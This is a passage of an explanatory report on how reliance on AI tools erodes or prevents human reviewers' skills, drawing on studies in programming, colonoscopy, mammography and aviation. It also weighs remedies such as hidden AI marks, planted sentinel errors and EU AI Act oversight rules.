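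Such a trial would need about 15,000 colonoscopies done without AI, including those from before AI was introduced, to show that the ADR had fallen four percentage points more in one group than in the other. It would need more if the effect varied widely among endoscopists. The three existing studies covered about 12,000 colonoscopies in total, many of them done with AI. A single hospital could not run a trial this large, but a health service as large as the Veterans Health Administration could.

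## How skill is lost, or never gained, when AI does the work

Most of the endoscopists in the colonoscopy studies were already good at finding adenomas when they started using CADe. Many future reviewers will learn their work with an AI system already in use, and may get caught in a feedback loop. People need skill to notice a system's errors, and they gain it by practising the work unaided. As the system takes over more of the work, they practise less and notice fewer errors. They then have less reason to distrust the system and may hand over even more work to it.

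Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so 10 escape. An update then cuts the errors to 20. Only 4 would escape if the reviewer still caught 80%, but if lack of practice has lowered the catch rate to 50%, 10 still escape. If a later fault raised the errors to 100, the reviewer would miss 50, compared with 20 at the original catch rate.

Nobody has followed the whole loop, but researchers have measured parts of it.

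| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Catching errors takes skill | Mixed: experience protected radiologists from wrong AI ratings in one experiment but did not predict who benefited from AI in another |
| Skill takes unaided practice | Randomised trials with learners, mostly short; conflicting studies of experts |
| The system reduces practice | A survey of pilots and counts of radiologists' readings |
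| Less skilled people hand over more | Inferred |

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three ways AI can leave people less able to work without it, and credits the distinction to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person already had. In never-skilling, a learner doesn't develop an ability because the AI does the thinking that would have built it. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's mistakes.

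A trainee radiologist who has always relied on the software's outlines may never learn to find faint tumours without them, which is called never-skilling. If the software regularly fails to outline one kind of tumour, and the trainee comes to think that such shadows are harmless, that is mis-skilling. Mis-skilling is harder to notice at work than never-skilling or deskilling (the loss of a skill someone once had), because a mis-skilled reviewer's judgments match the system's output.

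Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that even a professional programmer is a learner again when taking up an unfamiliar tool. This makes never-skilling easier to study than deskilling, because researchers can give people something new to learn, let a random half use AI, and test everyone without it the same day.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial of this kind for the AI company Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who programmed in Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution if asked.

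In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), engineers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap, described there as "17% lower", is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of those without AI. Because the study was small, the true gap could be from about 4 to 30 points. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

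The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining faults in code. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin think this is how those engineers learned to debug. Debugging is also one of the skills a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

The researchers then watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

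| How engineers used the AI | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | below 40% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | below 40% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | below 40% |
| Let it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 65% or more |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65% or more |
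| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

The average of 50% therefore includes both engineers who learned about as much as those without AI and engineers who learned far less. Those who asked only about concepts were also the second fastest of the six groups, so learning did not slow them down much. But the groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

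The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants that included a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group.

### Giving up sooner without AI

People who have just been using AI may also stop trying sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 beside the problem with the solution ready. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

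| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Problems before the test | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Test problems solved, after AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Test problems solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Test problems skipped, after AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Test problems skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Effect on solving (Cohen's d) | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |

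Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second experiment instead selected people with a short test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The reading experiment also tested people beforehand and found larger effects, though with far fewer people.

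Part of the gap is practice that the AI group missed, since people don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people with AI had only copied answers. The AI group also skipped more problems, which suggests another cause. Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than it did before. They did not test this. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping, whereas a professional usually has some reason to persist.

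In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints. This gap may not mean that hints protect people, because those who asked for them may have been keener or better at fractions to begin with. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI probably were, even if the easy test at the start didn't reveal it. They solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had any help.

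*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, has the same weakness. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. The study does show that people did better with AI than they could alone afterwards, so an employer can't judge a reviewer's own ability from work done with AI.

### AI as a teacher and as a substitute

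Researchers have to assign the type of help at random to find out whether it matters. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues that did this with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and a third without AI.

| | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
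|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | no detectable difference |

The hints prevented most or all of the harm, but the students who received them did no better in the exam than students who had never had AI, despite doing much better in practice.

AI can also help people learn more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who were not on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most used ChatGPT to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but had no advantage when they wrote another without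 help a week later.

The two groups spent equal time on the assignment, but the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They also knew their pay depended on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin's engineers, by contrast, were encouraged to work as fast as possible, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of what they solved. AI seems to help when learners spend the time it saves on understanding the material. Few offices use the time that way. The software company in He and colleagues' study, for example, asked its engineers for twice as many code changes.

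An AI system teaches when it explains, hints or corrects while the learner still attempts the task. It acts as a substitute when its answer replaces the attempt. The same chatbot can do both. Fan notes that no trial has yet randomised how much of the thinking people do. Trials have randomised only the tool or access to it, which doesn't determine how much students think, because they can use a hint passively or study a complete answer closely.

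Existing skill may also determine who benefits. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. The study was observational, so the elite programmers might have improved anyway.

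### Trainee endoscopists and radiologists

CADe leaves more of the work to the learner than a chatbot that writes the answer. A trainee endoscopist still does the whole examination, and gets immediate feedback when CADe draws a box around a polyp the trainee overlooked. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with CADe with three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each endoscopist's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI.

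| First 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found (ADR) | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| At least one sessile lesion found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| At least one advanced adenoma found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Time spent withdrawing the camera | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

Except for advanced adenomas, these differences are statistically significant if each patient is treated as an independent observation. But the study compared only six trainees, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite ADRs among trainees ranging from 14% to 36%. Even if all three CADe-trained endoscopists had outperformed the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The study was also retrospective, and the trainees were not randomly assigned to their training.

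The longer withdrawal time is the opposite of what a safety-net effect would produce. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught people to look more thoroughly, but this is only a possibility because withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents scored lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays: 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with the AI's scores always in view. They made smaller errors with AI, and a measure of their agreement with one another rose from 0.67 to 0.81. The paper presents this as evidence for AI as a training aid, but the residents never took a test without AI afterwards, so the results don't show whether they learned anything. The same limitation applies to a trial described in *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy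 Training*, where trainees' adenoma detection rate was 13 points higher while they used computer-aided detection.

Savardi and colleagues also looked at what happened when the AI was wrong. The score runs from 0 to 18, and expert radiologists considered an error of up to 2 points acceptable. When the AI was off by between 2 and 3 points, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. When it was off by more than 3, the residents' errors stopped growing. The residents apparently recognised large errors but followed moderate ones, which is how mis-skilling might begin. But some of those X-rays may have been hard for everyone, and the residents did not read the same images without AI, so nobody can tell how many of their errors came from the AI.

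Software designed for teaching has a better record, though the studies are very small. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images. The average score was 52 for those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis, 54 for those taught by an expert, and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that AI training improved students' reading of hip fractures but not of chest X-rays. The students learning to read hip fractures practised on 100 cases, and those learning to read chest X-rays practised on only 15.

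*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals might keep AI from trainees until they have basic competence. That would guard against never-skilling, but if Orzeszko and colleagues are right, trainee endoscopists would lose a useful learning aid. The case for waiting is stronger for systems that deliver a finished diagnosis.

### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. All had learned to fly without it, but only two still practised, even occasionally, with both the autopilot and the guidance display off. None practised navigating with the older radio equipment.

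The pilots' physical skills had mostly lasted. While flying by hand during arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, by 732 feet on average. With the autopilot they did so in 1 of 48, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble with the mental work that the flight computer normally does, such as tracking the aircraft's position, planning the next step and recognising a failed instrument. When they had to navigate without the computer, they missed an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet.

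This fits a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, in which pilots stopped flying altogether for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight got much worse.

The pilots in the 2014 study were still flying and were supposed to check the computer's navigation throughout. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at the mental tasks. Supervising may therefore preserve skill if the supervisor keeps working out what the system should do next. But weak navigation skills could instead cause the mind-wandering, since pilots who find navigation difficult may also find it harder to follow what the computer is doing. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots navigated earlier in their careers, so they could only infer that skill had been lost.

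Reading a mammogram takes mostly perception and judgement, and little physical skill. If the pattern from aviation also holds in radiology, radiologists' skill will fade faster than physical skills do. No one has tested this, and the ability to recognise a tumour may fade more slowly than the memory of a procedure.

### The supply of future reviewers

Experienced reviewers started as juniors who did routine work and had it corrected. AI is good at much of that work. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors learn skills that manuals don't teach. Fan also cites two early studies that found less junior hiring at firms adopting AI. Neither the models nor the studies show that reviewers are already in short supply, and firms also cut junior hiring for other reasons.

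A shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a country has 100 specialists who each work for 30 years. About 3.3 retire each year, and the same number of newly trained specialists replace them. Training takes five years. If hospitals halve the number of training places today, the number of specialists stays at 100 for five years, because people already in training still arrive. After 15 years, the number has fallen to 83. Restoring the places then would have no effect for another five years.

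Radiologists in the MASAI trial did 44% fewer readings with AI. Fewer specialists may be enough if AI reduces the work in this way, but beginners also learn from those readings, so there is less practice available to train new reviewers.

Juniors who do get a post may learn less from their colleagues. In an Anthropic study of engineers, some reported fewer chances for mentoring because people now took their questions to the company's model Claude first. One said junior colleagues came with questions less often. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, some clinicians worried that doctors would "stop practising interpretation" of heart traces if software supplied the diagnosis, though others thought the software could help teach it. These are opinions from interviews and don't measure what the juniors can do.

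### Skills that reviewers might do without

People have handed many skills to machines without regret, and some losses of skill may not matter. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* lists "restructuring" as one possible future, in which doctors memorise less and get better at validating AI output. But validating that output may depend on the skill they are expected to lose.

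How much skill a reviewer needs depends on whether they have another way to check the work. Someone who can compare a figure with the company's accounts doesn't need to be good at writing reports. A programmer can often run the code, and Anthropic expects remembering exact syntax to matter less than reading code, debugging it and understanding its design. But the engineers who learned with AI fell furthest behind in debugging, a skill that reviewers still need. Automatic checks don't remove the need for skill either. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often missed defects that the checks had not revealed.

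The pilots are a similar case. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the old radio equipment, which a modern pilot seldom needs. Keeping track of where the aircraft should be matters more, because a pilot who can't do it can't notice that the computer is following the wrong route. US regulators have taken this view, and according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, they expect pilots to maintain manual skills and continually check that the automation's output is reasonable.

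Some skills also matter because others build on them. A calculator can do fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. Their experiments tested adults and did not examine this claim. Trainee radiologists might similarly need to see thousands of ordinary mammograms to learn what healthy tissue looks like. Software can sort most of those correctly, but a trainee who has seen few of them may be worse at recognising what is unusual.

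When the software leaves a cancer unmarked on a mammogram, a radiologist can catch it at the time of reading only by searching the image, and that is the skill that might fade. A screening programme could reasonably accept that loss if it stopped asking radiologists to search unmarked images and had them judge only the marked areas. It would still need some people who could search well, to find out whether the software was missing more cancers than before, and they would have to learn on images without its marks.

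## Ways to keep review effective, and what each costs

Most ways of keeping reviewers effective use up some of the time the AI saved. They also address different problems. Practice without AI may preserve a radiologist's skill but doesn't help one who is bored, and a bonus for catching errors won't help someone who can no longer recognise them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest measure is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, so that its marks can't narrow the reviewer's search. This may only reduce the safety-net effect, because a radiologist who knows that the software will check the image afterwards still has a reason to look less carefully.

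Radiologists can also defer to the AI after judging first. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, those who judged first followed the altered ratings almost as often as those who saw the ratings first. Under a stricter rule, if a radiologist suspected cancer before seeing the AI's result, a second radiologist would have to agree before the clinic called the mammogram normal. If radiologists withdrew ten suspicions per 1,000 women, this rule would require ten more readings.

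The extra time this measure takes depends on how long an independent judgement takes. Reading a mammogram takes well under a minute. In the *GDPval* test, by contrast, experts took nearly four times as long to do a task as to review a draft, so an expert who worked out the answer first would lose the whole benefit of the AI. Even in screening, the measure loses the time saved by reading low-risk images faster, but it keeps the saving from using fewer readers. MASAI's radiologists were told to read the images before displaying the AI's marks, and they still did 44% fewer readings.

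Having radiologists record a verdict before they see the AI's marks fails if they rush that verdict because they know they can change it. A clinic can check for this by comparing first verdicts with the cancers it later confirms. This also gives the clinic a running record of how well its radiologists read without the marks.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

A programme can also let the AI decide the cases where it is reliable and keep people for the rest, so that reviewers don't spend effort on cases that seldom need it. Agarwal and colleagues' results favoured this approach for chest X-rays. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested it on 41,469 Dutch screening examinations from 2003 to 2018, as described in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

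The AI estimated the chance of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the estimate for the most suspicious region, which is highest when the chance of cancer is near 50% and falls as it approaches 0% or 100%. If the AI was certain, it cleared or recalled the woman without a radiologist. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The team set the thresholds using data from half the women and tested them on the other half.

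The AI was certain about 38% of examinations, which reduced the radiologists' workload by the same share. The hybrid strategy had a recall rate of 23.6 per 1,000 and a detection rate of 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for ordinary double reading. Two of the cancers that RSNA illustrates had scores too low for recall, but the AI was uncertain about them, so radiologists would have seen both. A third, an in situ cancer in a 52-year-old woman, received a low score with high certainty, so the hybrid strategy would have missed it. In the original screening, one radiologist had called the examination normal and the other had suspected cancer.

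About 9.8 per 1,000 of the "certain" examinations, which the AI would decide alone, came from women with cancer, compared with 8.6 per 1,000 of the uncertain ones. This is partly because the AI also classifies some obvious tumours as "certain". The AI would decide alone for roughly four in ten women with cancer.

If the AI recalls a healthy woman, doctors examine her and discover the mistake, but if it clears a woman with cancer, nobody looks again until she has symptoms or comes to the next screening. Verboom suggests that women might find the use of AI more acceptable if radiologists also reviewed its recalls. The press release gives these as "19% of women", which must mean 19% of recalls, or about 4.5 per 1,000 women. Having two radiologists review them would add only nine readings per 1,000 women to a total of about 1,240. That would spare some women needless tests, but wouldn't protect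 those the AI had wrongly cleared.

Checking a random sample of the mammograms the AI clears wouldn't protect women much either. In a programme with 100,000 women, the AI would clear about 37,500 by itself. Its sensitivity on the examinations it was certain about was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading, so about 54 of the cleared women would have cancer. Rereading one in 20 of these mammograms would take almost 1,900 readings, and the sample would include two or three of those cancers, some of which might not be visible. If a software update doubled the number of misses, the sample would include five or six, and the programme couldn't tell the increase from chance. Testing the new version on stored mammograms with known cancers before using it would work better.

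Clearing more examinations saves more work but misses more cancers. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an early test on 2,652 examinations, removing the lowest-scoring 17% would have lost 1% of the cases that radiologists had correctly flagged, and removing 47% would have lost 7%. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, which used 122,969 Norwegian examinations, reports a smaller loss. Clearing the bottom half of the scores would have reduced the detection rate from 6.1 to 6.0 per 1,000, and clearing all but the top score would have reduced it to 5.3.

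All three studies used old readings, so their results depend on radiologists reading the remaining mammograms as they did before. Those mammograms are also harder to read. Verboom, quoted in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, says radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. This adds to the doubt about Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that human reviewers settle 90% of cases regardless of difficulty. Verboom's team is planning a prospective study. For now, the team's paper, as quoted by AJMC, suggests a more cautious version in which the AI decides alone only when it is certain that a mammogram is low-risk.

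### Planting known errors

Dividing the cases works only while reviewers remain careful with those they still receive, and rewarding them for correct results becomes extremely expensive as AI errors become rare. Yin and colleagues propose "sentinel" tasks instead. With probability ρ (rho), the employer shows the reviewer a deliberately wrong output for which it knows the right answer. The reviewer receives a bonus b for correcting it, but can't tell in advance which outputs are sentinels.

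Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a reviewer chooses a share e of errors to catch, and that this takes effort worth e²/2 dollars per output. The reviewer's expected gain from each output is

ρ × b × e − e²/2

Catching slightly more errors is worthwhile until the extra effort, e, equals the extra expected bonus, ρ × b, so the best choice is e = ρ × b. The AI's own error rate does not affect this choice, because the employer pays the bonus only for errors it planted. If the employer instead paid R for every correct result, the best e would be the AI's error rate times R, so effort would fall as the AI improved.

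With sentinels in 5% of outputs and a bonus of $16, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, whatever the AI's error rate. The table compares this with paying the reviewer for correct results, with the payment set to keep the reviewer equally careful.

| AI error rate | Average pay per output, correct results | Average pay per output, sentinels | Sentinel pay per real error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
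| 5% | $15.84 | $0.64 | $17 |
| 0.5% | $159.84 | $0.64 | $168 |
| 0.05% | $1,599.84 | $0.64 | $1,684 |

Sentinels keep the reviewer careful at a constant cost, but the cost of preventing each real error still rises as errors become rarer. As in Lijo's model of checking time, the employer must still decide whether the remaining errors are worth finding. The figures leave out the cost of preparing sentinels and the time reviewers spend on outputs whose answers the employer already knows. Planting sentinels in only 1% of outputs, with a bonus of $80, would produce the same effort.

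Sentinels may also help with lapses of attention. If the AI errs in 0.5% of outputs and the employer plants errors in another 5%, about 1 in 18 outputs the reviewer sees will be wrong, instead of 1 in 200. If the low-prevalence effect applies, even a reviewer who doesn't care about the bonus should miss fewer errors, but will probably also raise more false alarms.

An employer can make sentinels by altering correct outputs, for instance by moving a box on an image. This easily produces many sentinels, but the errors must resemble the AI's real ones. The employer can also reuse real AI mistakes that people have since corrected, which are more realistic but require a stock of such mistakes. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds to make sentinels harder for reviewers to recognise.

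Their evidence comes from theory and from simulations in which reviewers respond to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes. Using data from an opinion survey and from protein research, they calculate that their full method, which also selects the most informative items to label, costs about 70% to 80% less for the same statistical precision.

*When Thinking Pays Off* gives some experimental support for well-aimed bonuses. Its 180 participants classified distorted images, choosing each time whether to accept an AI's answer or work it out themselves. One group earned a reward for each correct answer. The other two earned half that reward, plus a bonus for getting an answer right on their own. The group that could earn the bonus on every image pursued it at the expense of accuracy. The group whose bonus was twice as large, but applied only where the AI had low confidence, relied on wrong advice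 less, and the combined human-AI results improved. However, the researchers could see who had chosen to work alone, whereas a clinic can't see whether a radiologist has searched an image.

Airport security has long used planted cases. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener it was artificial. This gives screeners practice and feedback. It also gives the airport a detection score, which it couldn't get from real bombs because they are far too rare. But the score covers only planted threats, and screeners may learn to recognise the pictures.

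A sentinel for a radiologist using AI would be an old mammogram with a known cancer that the software had not marked. The clinic would have to keep the fictional patient out of its real records and ensure that nobody invited her for tests. It would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise a radiologist could earn every bonus by recalling all the women. Sentinels are harder to create for endoscopists, because nobody can plant a polyp in a patient. A hospital could test endoscopists on recorded videos, but they would know it was a test.

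### Quicker checks and fewer prompts

In Lijo's model, making errors easier to find saves time and lets fewer errors through. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend showing the exact passages each claim is based on, separating evidence from inference, and pointing out where sources conflict. For important decisions, they would also require reviewers to justify the decision in their own words and take deliberate steps before acting.

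They present an argument without new data, citing studies in which explanations did not reliably correct people's trust in AI. The redesigned display for checking computer agents, described earlier, also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. A cited source can do harm if it lends authority to a claim it doesn't support, which Kasneci and Kasneci call "legitimacy laundering".

In image reading, better explanations help mainly with false flags, because a radiologist can examine the reason for a mark and reject the mark. When the software misses a cancer, there is no explanation to examine.

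Written justifications take time as well. At 30 seconds each, they would add more than eight hours to the reading of 1,000 mammograms. If radiologists wrote them only for the 40 flagged mammograms in the earlier example, they would add 20 minutes. Reviewers can also fill them with stock phrases.

Adjusting how often the AI prompts the endoscopist is meant to reduce distraction and false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues (2025) give false-positive rates of 1.44% to 3.40% for endoscopy systems and warn that repeated alerts may cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* recommends prioritizing findings the endoscopist can act on.

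Delaying the box that marks a suspected polyp is one way to remove false alarms that vanish quickly. In Troya and colleagues' experiment, the software typically marked a polyp after about one second, and people without it reacted after about three. With a one-second delay, the box would usually still appear before the person reacted. But the software would then never mark growths that left the view within two seconds, and those may be the ones the endoscopist most needs help with.

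Flagging fewer mammograms for radiologists can do more harm than good. Suppose a clinic raises the software's threshold so that it flags 20 fewer healthy women and 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women screened. If radiologists find 95% of flagged cancers and 39% of unflagged ones, they miss about one more cancer per 9,000 women. At 20 seconds per flag, the clinic saves about an hour of reading for each additional missed cancer. Some women would also avoid needless tests, but the change would have to spare a great many women to be justified.

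### Scheduled work without AI

Hospitals could protect doctors' skills by having them work regularly with the AI switched off, and could use those sessions to monitor how well they perform without it. Olabintan and colleagues recommend that endoscopists who use AI keep training in core detection skills.

A proper test of whether unaided work preserves skill would randomly assign endoscopists to different amounts of it. None of the three colonoscopy studies did this, but two included regular work without AI. After the Polish centres installed the software, endoscopists still did nearly half of the study's colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the fall in detection there, that much unaided work did not prevent it. At the Japanese hospital, half of the examination rooms had no CADe, and unaided detection did not fall over three years. Neither study had a comparison group that always used AI,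 so it is unclear whether the unaided work helped.

Days without AI would help most if endoscopists lose skill through lack of practice. If they have instead formed a habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear, they might just search poorly on those days unless somebody reminds them to search carefully or gives them feedback.

Doing some colonoscopies without AI means that endoscopists miss some patients' adenomas. Suppose a clinic does 3,000 colonoscopies a year, a tenth of them without AI, and that AI raises the adenoma detection rate by five percentage points. Each year, endoscopists would find no adenomas in about 15 patients in whom they would have found at least one with AI. Radiologists can avoid most missed findings of this kind by reading a batch of mammograms unaided, then running the software before the results go out.

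Monitoring is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the ADR from 28% to 22%, the clinic would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies before the fall and 810 after it. At 300 a year, each set would take almost three years. The results might also be too favourable if endoscopists try harder on unaided days. Large hospitals or groups of clinics could collect the data faster, but would learn little about any one endoscopist.

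### What the EU and the European endoscopy society require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them. Makers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

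The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment and education among the first group. The law firm CMS places medical devices in the second, so the later date applies to most screening software.

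Some systems may be exempt from the rules for longer. Another law firm, COBALT, says that a system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes substantially, and that the law doesn't define "substantially". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission may limit the Act's application where a sector's own laws already contain equivalent AI rules.

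Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of AI errors that overseers must catch, and doesn't require anyone to measure it. A regulator could argue that oversight can't be called effective without such evidence, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing doesn't easily cover effective oversight. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, points out that the duty of awareness is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on makers neglects the working conditions that cause automation bias. A manual with a clear warning might satisfy that duty, but a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still miss a tumour that the AI didn't mark.

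In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends what endoscopists should learn before they adopt AI, what their core training should contain, and how they should maintain their performance. The society developed these recommendations through a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions until they largely agree. Their agreement doesn't show that the training works.

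The curriculum comes closer than Article 14 to requiring evidence, because it calls for attention to performance indicators throughout the introduction of an AI system. The value of these indicators as a check on oversight depends on how hospitals collect them. An adenoma detection rate measured with the software on reflects the combined performance of endoscopist and software. To learn whether endoscopists catch the software's misses, a hospital would have to measure their unaided detection or test them on polyps the software had failed to mark.

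### Two measures for one clinic

Suppose a clinic reads 20,000 mammograms a year, each by one radiologist who can see the AI's marks. As in the earlier example, the software leaves about 19 visible cancers unmarked each year. If the Nottingham rates apply, the radiologists would find about 14 of these without AI but only seven or eight with it, so they would miss about six more cancers a year by relying on the marks. The clinic considers two remedies: hiding the marks until the radiologist has recorded a verdict, and planting 200 old mammograms with unmarked cancers.

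The comparison assumes that a separate first verdict adds 10 seconds per mammogram, that a planted case takes 10 minutes to prepare and remove, plus 30 seconds to read, and that each remedy recovers half of the lost cancers.

| Each year | Hiding the marks at first | Planting 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff time | 56 hours | 35 hours |
| Extra cancers found | 3 | 3 |
| Staff time per extra cancer | 19 hours | 12 hours |

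Planting takes less staff time here, but only if each planted case takes less than about 16 minutes to prepare and remove. The comparison depends more on the assumption that both remedies work equally well. If most of the loss comes from deference, as Pesapane and colleagues' results suggest, hiding the marks might recover only half a cancer a year, or 111 hours of staff time per extra cancer. Planting might recover none if radiologists learn to recognise the planted cases.

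Either remedy could also make radiologists recall more healthy women. One more recall per 1,000 would mean 20 more women recalled each year. At an hour of staff time each, that would add 20 hours of work, nearly as much as the difference in hours between the two remedies.

The clinic could find out which assumptions hold by using both remedies for a year and choosing at random the days on which it hides the marks. About 100 planted cases would fall on days with the marks hidden and about 100 on days with them shown. If hiding the marks raised detection of the planted cancers from 39% to 71%, the clinic would almost certainly see the difference. It would have only about a 60% chance of seeing a difference half that size, and might need a second year to be sure.
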